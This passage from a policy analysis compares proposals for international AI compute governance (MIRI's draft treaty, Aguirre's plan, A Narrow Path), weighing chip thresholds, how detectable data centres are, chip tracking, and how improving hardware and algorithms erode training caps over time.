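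The difference is clearer if the firm wants to build a general system whose abilities it can't predict. *A Narrow Path* prohibits that. Aguirre might let the firm go ahead if it could get its safety plan approved and later show that the risk was below a set level. A firm that can't predict what its system will do would struggle to show this, so it may often be refused under his plan too. But his plan lets the firm make its case, so a better method of proving safety would be worth money to it.

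Aguirre expects *A Narrow Path* to need more political will than his own plan, which is plausible. Under *A Narrow Path*, the company would have to dismantle its largest site, and governments would have to hand the most advanced research to a body they didn't control. His plan would require less of both, though persuading chip buyers to accept a governor would also take some political will.

Someone who thinks either plan would be much better than the current race can reasonably support both. But the plans are not fully compatible, because GUARD would probably want to train above 10^27 FLOP, which Aguirre's caps would prohibit until countries agreed to raise them.

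### Are these plans "chip bans"?

"Chip ban" is the wrong term for what the company would face under most of the plans. MIRI's draft and Aguirre's plan would both let it keep 150,000 of the chips in question. The term fits the site limit in *A Narrow Path* better, but the company could still keep all its chips under that limit if it spread them across more sites.

Critics have a better case about small owners. They argue that an owner who is legally required to move their chips or let inspectors in, and can't realistically do either, has lost the right to have them. MIRI's own wording gives them some support. Scher and colleagues write that their coalition "prohibits large concentrations of chips" outside monitored facilities, where "large" means more than sixteen H100-equivalents.

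*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* replies that using the chips remotely, as cloud customers do, isn't "overly onerous". That is true for a lot of research. A student who trains small language models overnight would barely notice that the machine was in another city. But cloud customers chose the arrangement and can leave it. A university may have bought its own hardware because it works with patient records that can't leave the campus, or with robots that need an instant response. Moving the chips would end that work, even though the university would still own them.

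The critics are right about private owners, who can't realistically get a house monitored. Few of them own more than sixteen H100s, but people who build home computers from second-hand server parts have some reason to worry, because a limit fixed in FLOP/s doesn't rise as old chips get cheaper. Aguirre says that the gap between advanced AI hardware and consumer hardware would leave most buyers largely unaffected, which is more reassuring if the threshold is a thousand H100s than if it is sixteen.

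Aguirre points out that manufacturers already restrict hardware remotely. Apple can lock a stolen phone, and IBM and Intel sell machines with extra capacity that they unlock later. These examples show that the technology for remote permission works, but not that customers would accept this use of it. Apple locks a phone to protect its owner, and IBM's customers get the capacity they pay for, whereas a governor could refuse permission to an owner who had paid in full. The refusal would be a ban only while it lasted, but the firm would have to plan for that possibility whenever it signed a contract with a customer.

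MIRI could meet much of the objection from universities without raising its threshold. The draft treaty requires covered clusters to be in declared facilities that inspectors can reach, and it doesn't rule out campus computer rooms. But it also requires that chips not be spread over more sites than the agency can monitor. The number of universities that could keep their chips on campus would therefore depend mainly on how many inspectors governments were willing to pay for.

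## Whether clusters near the thresholds can be found, and how long the numbers hold

Inspectors can only visit clusters they know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) concludes that outsiders can find most data centres with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents but are much less likely to find smaller ones. Every plan starts its oversight below that size, and MIRI's limit of 16 is about 600 times smaller. The thresholds also become less effective over time, because chips get faster and developers learn to do more with the same computation.

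### What outsiders can see

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three jobs: keeping known facilities within the rules, making sure new chips go to such facilities, and finding undeclared chips. They ask how small a facility can get before the methods for each job stop working. Only the search for undeclared chips fails as sites shrink. Size matters little for known facilities, where inspectors can already check the chips, or for new chips, because so few companies make the essential parts. For example, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory.

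A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW, and its cooling equipment looks out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 looks much like other commercial buildings from above. A hundred H100-equivalents fit inside a 12-metre container and draw about 100 kW, which would not stand out among the millions of mid-sized business customers in the United States.

The figure of 10,000 rests on a single study, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. In that study, Joshua Clymer tested a program for recognising data centres. It found every one above 10 MW and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could be closer to 4,000 H100-equivalents than to 10,000. Intelligence agencies may also be able to find smaller sites than researchers can.

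But the estimate assumes that nobody is trying to hide a cluster. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out undeclared sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site of 100,000 would be hard to conceal.

The conversion from megawatts to chips is rough too. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic and Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and a power capacity of 1.1 GW. At that ratio, a 10 MW site would hold about 6,400 H100-equivalents.

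The next table sets the plans' hardware thresholds against the 10,000 figure, assuming 1 kW per H100-equivalent.

| Threshold | H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Compared with 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: monitoring | 8 | 8 kW | 1,250 times smaller |
| MIRI: monitored facility | 16 | 16 kW | 625 times smaller |
| *A Narrow Path*: licence | 101 | 0.1 MW | 99 times smaller |
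| Aguirre: permission from a governor | 1,010 | 1 MW | 10 times smaller |
| *A Narrow Path*: prohibition | 10,100 | 10 MW | About the same |

Satellites could therefore probably find any data centre that exceeds the site limit in *A Narrow Path*. The limit is a round power of ten, so it may match what satellites can detect only by coincidence, but the match makes it much easier to enforce than the plan's licensing threshold.

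The blind spot matters more when the training cap is lower. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s could perform about 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP in a nine-month run. Satellites alone could therefore support a cap of about 10^26 FLOP or higher, as long as nobody hid a larger site. They would help little with MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP, which the same 10,000 chips would pass in three days.

### How many sites there are to check

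If inspectors can't tell which buildings contain AI chips, they could in principle visit every data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten use 2023 estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, the power draw of about a hundred H100s. These figures include data centres of every kind, but the count above 10 MW is probably too low because it misses many company-owned and Chinese sites.

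Fifty teams, each inspecting one site a week, could visit 1,325 data centres in about six months, but they would need almost four years for 10,000 and more than eleven for 30,000. They would still miss a cluster of sixteen H100s in a university basement, because nobody lists such a room as a data centre.

MIRI concedes that clusters below 100 chips may be difficult to find. Its plan would have governments require owners to declare them, rather than rely on satellites, and check the declarations against distributors' sales and financial records. Governments could also interview technicians who know how to build data centres, and send the police after suspected smugglers. International inspectors would oversee each country's search, and whistleblowers could report clusters the search missed.

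This answer works for most owners. A university with 24 H100s has an invoice, an inventory and a legal department, and little reason to risk prosecution to keep its chips on site. The answer is less convincing for a small group that bought its chips second-hand. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that small facilities have fewer employees and a lower public profile, so fewer people might reveal them.

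The hardest case is a government that doesn't want its own search to succeed. MIRI admits that overseeing the search might not be enough if a country deliberately undermined it, and would fall back on intelligence gathering and challenge inspections. But inspectors have to know where to look, and outsiders would often struggle to locate clusters below 10,000 H100-equivalents. *How to Catch a GPU* doesn't address how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. A limit of sixteen can therefore work as a law for private owners, but it can't give one government much assurance that another is complying.

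### Who owns the chips

It is easier to find out who owns AI chips than where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's figures for 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the company that owns them, but had identified the facilities that house about 15%. Its project to identify facilities covered only large sites. Knowing the owner helps a lot because a government can order a company to say where its chips are.

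Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That million is a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but small clusters are the more likely problem. If all the missing chips were as fast as H100s, they could form a thousand clusters of 1,000, each of which could pass MIRI's training cap in about a month at 40% utilisation.

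Governments could stop this stock from growing by tracking chips from the factory onwards. They would then need to search only for chips sold before the tracking began. Any delay in starting would matter a lot, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November). If that rate held steady, 60% of all the computing power ever sold would be less than a year old. Tracking that started today would cover most of the world's AI computing power within a year, unless the agreement also cut production. Waiting another year would leave 2.5 times as much untracked.

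This is a reason to track chips early, whatever the threshold. Hidden new chips matter less under Aguirre's plan because they would need a governor's permission to keep working in a large cluster.

### What faster chips do to a hardware limit

As chips get faster, it takes fewer to reach a limit set in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPU AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of two million H100s. That is 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, so seven of these chips in one place would exceed MIRI's limit.

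The price of reaching the limit is also falling. Since 2023, the computing power a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year, according to Epoch AI. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025. If the trend continued, the same computing power would cost about $68,000 in 2030 and $9,300 in 2035. Few individuals own that much computing power now, but at $9,300 the limit would apply to many hobbyists.

Aguirre's threshold for needing permission should hold for longer than MIRI's limit, because a thousand H100s cost about $30 million. On the same trend, that computing power would cost about $560,000 in 2035, a little more than hardware at MIRI's limit did in 2025. Aguirre admits that his system would catch hardware in "smaller and smaller clusters (or even individual GPUs)". He cites a study in which the cost of a given level of performance fell by about 30% a year. If that continued, he writes,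 AI and consumer chips might overlap significantly, and the hardware needed for powerful AI "could become uncomfortably small".

A regulator could avoid covering small owners by raising the limit as chips improve, or by counting devices regardless of speed. Either change would let people assemble more unmonitored computing power each year. A fixed limit on computing power would hold that amount constant, but it would apply to more people over time.

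More efficient chips can also make clusters harder to find. Satellites detect buildings and cooling equipment, whose size depends on how much power a site uses. If new chips did twice as much computation per watt, a 10 MW site would hold 20,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. The largest cluster that might escape notice would then have twice the computing capacity, even if search methods stayed the same.

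### What better algorithms do to a training cap

A study Aguirre cites found that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable systems followed the same trend, Aguirre writes, a computation limit "would not be a useful one for very long". MIRI cites an estimate of about a threefold fall each year.

These rates give a rough idea of how soon dangerous training could move into unmonitored clusters. Performing 10^27 FLOP in nine months takes about 107,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. The table shows how long it would take for better algorithms alone to let smaller clusters achieve the same result in nine months. The last column assumes that a research ban slowed algorithmic progress to a factor of 1.5 a year, a rate chosen only for illustration.

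| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | 3 times a year | 2.5 times a year | 1.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (roughly the smallest visible from outside) | 2.2 years | 2.6 years | 5.8 years |
| 1,010 (Aguirre's lower threshold) | 4.2 years | 5.1 years | 11 years |
| 101 (licence under *A Narrow Path*) | 6.3 years | 7.6 years | 17 years |
| 16 (MIRI's limit) | 8.0 years | 9.6 years | 22 years |

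In two or three years, an AI that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today could be trained at a site too small for satellites to spot. The estimates are crude, since progress in image recognition may be a poor guide to progress in general AI, and nobody knows whether the improvements can continue for a decade. A breakthrough could also shorten all the times. But the order of the rows shows that lower thresholds hold longer, which is a real advantage, and the last column shows why MIRI puts so much weight on banning research. *A Narrow Path* aims to last twenty years, but even at the slow rate its licensing threshold would hold for only seventeen.

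A new flagship model doesn't always need a bigger training run. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI got better returns from scaling up post-training. The total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher. Aguirre's definition wouldn't count discarded experimental models, so GPT-5 might look less advanced than GPT-4.5 by the official figure. MIRI's lower cap on post-training covers this kind of progress better, at least on chips that inspectors can see.

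Limits on the speed of a running model also become less effective over time. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each FLOP/s therefore did about 1.8 times as much work as a year earlier. If that continued, a system running at Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s could do about ten times as much work after four years.

### Whether any training run has passed 10^27 FLOP

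In March 2025, Aguirre proposed a cap of 10^27 FLOP, which was comfortably above every existing model. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that the first model to pass even 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Some developer has probably passed Aguirre's cap by now, but Epoch AI's published summary doesn't include such a run.

By September 2025, Epoch AI had estimated Grok 4's training compute at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, half the cap. The RAND Forecasting Initiative cited this figure in *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), where it asked forecasters whether anyone would reach 10^27 FLOP before June 2027.

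Epoch AI's summary of its findings still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but the summary seems out of date. It puts the largest AI data centre at 700,000 H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI's November update puts Colossus 2 in Memphis at 1.5 million. At 40% utilisation, Colossus 2 could perform 10^27 FLOP in about 20 days.

The trend also suggests that the largest training runs have passed the cap. According to Epoch AI, training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. If the largest run had grown at that rate from September 2025, it would have passed 10^27 FLOP around February 2026 and reached about 3.5 × 10^27 by December. One forecaster, working from the hardware available to the leading companies, put the largest runs of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP and thought that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was probably one of them.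 This isn't proof, because individual models can fall below the trend, as GPT-5 did.

Where developers disclose too little, Epoch AI has had to infer training compute from benchmark scores. This method would overestimate the compute used by an unusually efficient model. A legal cap can't rest on such guesses, so regulators would need the developers' own records and a way to check them.

If a model above 10^27 FLOP is already in use, adopting Aguirre's plan would be more disruptive than it would have been in 2025. His highest risk tier prohibits deployment as well as training, so the developer would have to withdraw the model unless countries agreed to lift the cap. Aguirre originally chose 10^27 because no model had reached it, so a government would also have to justify that number differently or choose another.

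### How the plans would change their numbers

Aguirre would let an international agency lower his caps as algorithms improve, or raise them if that is safe. He suggests provable safety guarantees as the standard.

Lowering the thresholds would be hard in practice. To keep pace with a 2.5-fold annual improvement for three years, the agency would have to cut the training cap from 10^27 to about 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Training Grok 4 took roughly eight times that much. The agency would then have to exempt existing models, which would reward the companies that trained them first, or ask countries to give up systems that people already rely on.

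The international agency in MIRI's proposal could cut the limit from sixteen H100-equivalents to eight, but if the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, that would offset less than eight months of progress. To keep the two-year margin while lowering the training cap at the same rate, the agency would have to cut the hardware limit to about five H100s after one year and to less than one after three years.

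Unlike a schedule of cuts, the capability tests in the Pause Button paper and *A Narrow Path* would measure what AI can do, but they could be run only after someone had built the model.

Growth in the number of large models also creates pressure to raise the thresholds that trigger reporting or a licence. Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030 (61 to 528 across its scenarios). The number above 10^25, where the Aguirre and ControlAI proposals both begin oversight of training, would be higher. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to cope with many models or raise the threshold over time. Growth would be slower under a training cap, but a reporting threshold could still cover far more developers than a small agency had planned for. Raising the threshold would reduce the agency's work, but better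 algorithms would meanwhile be making the models below it more capable.
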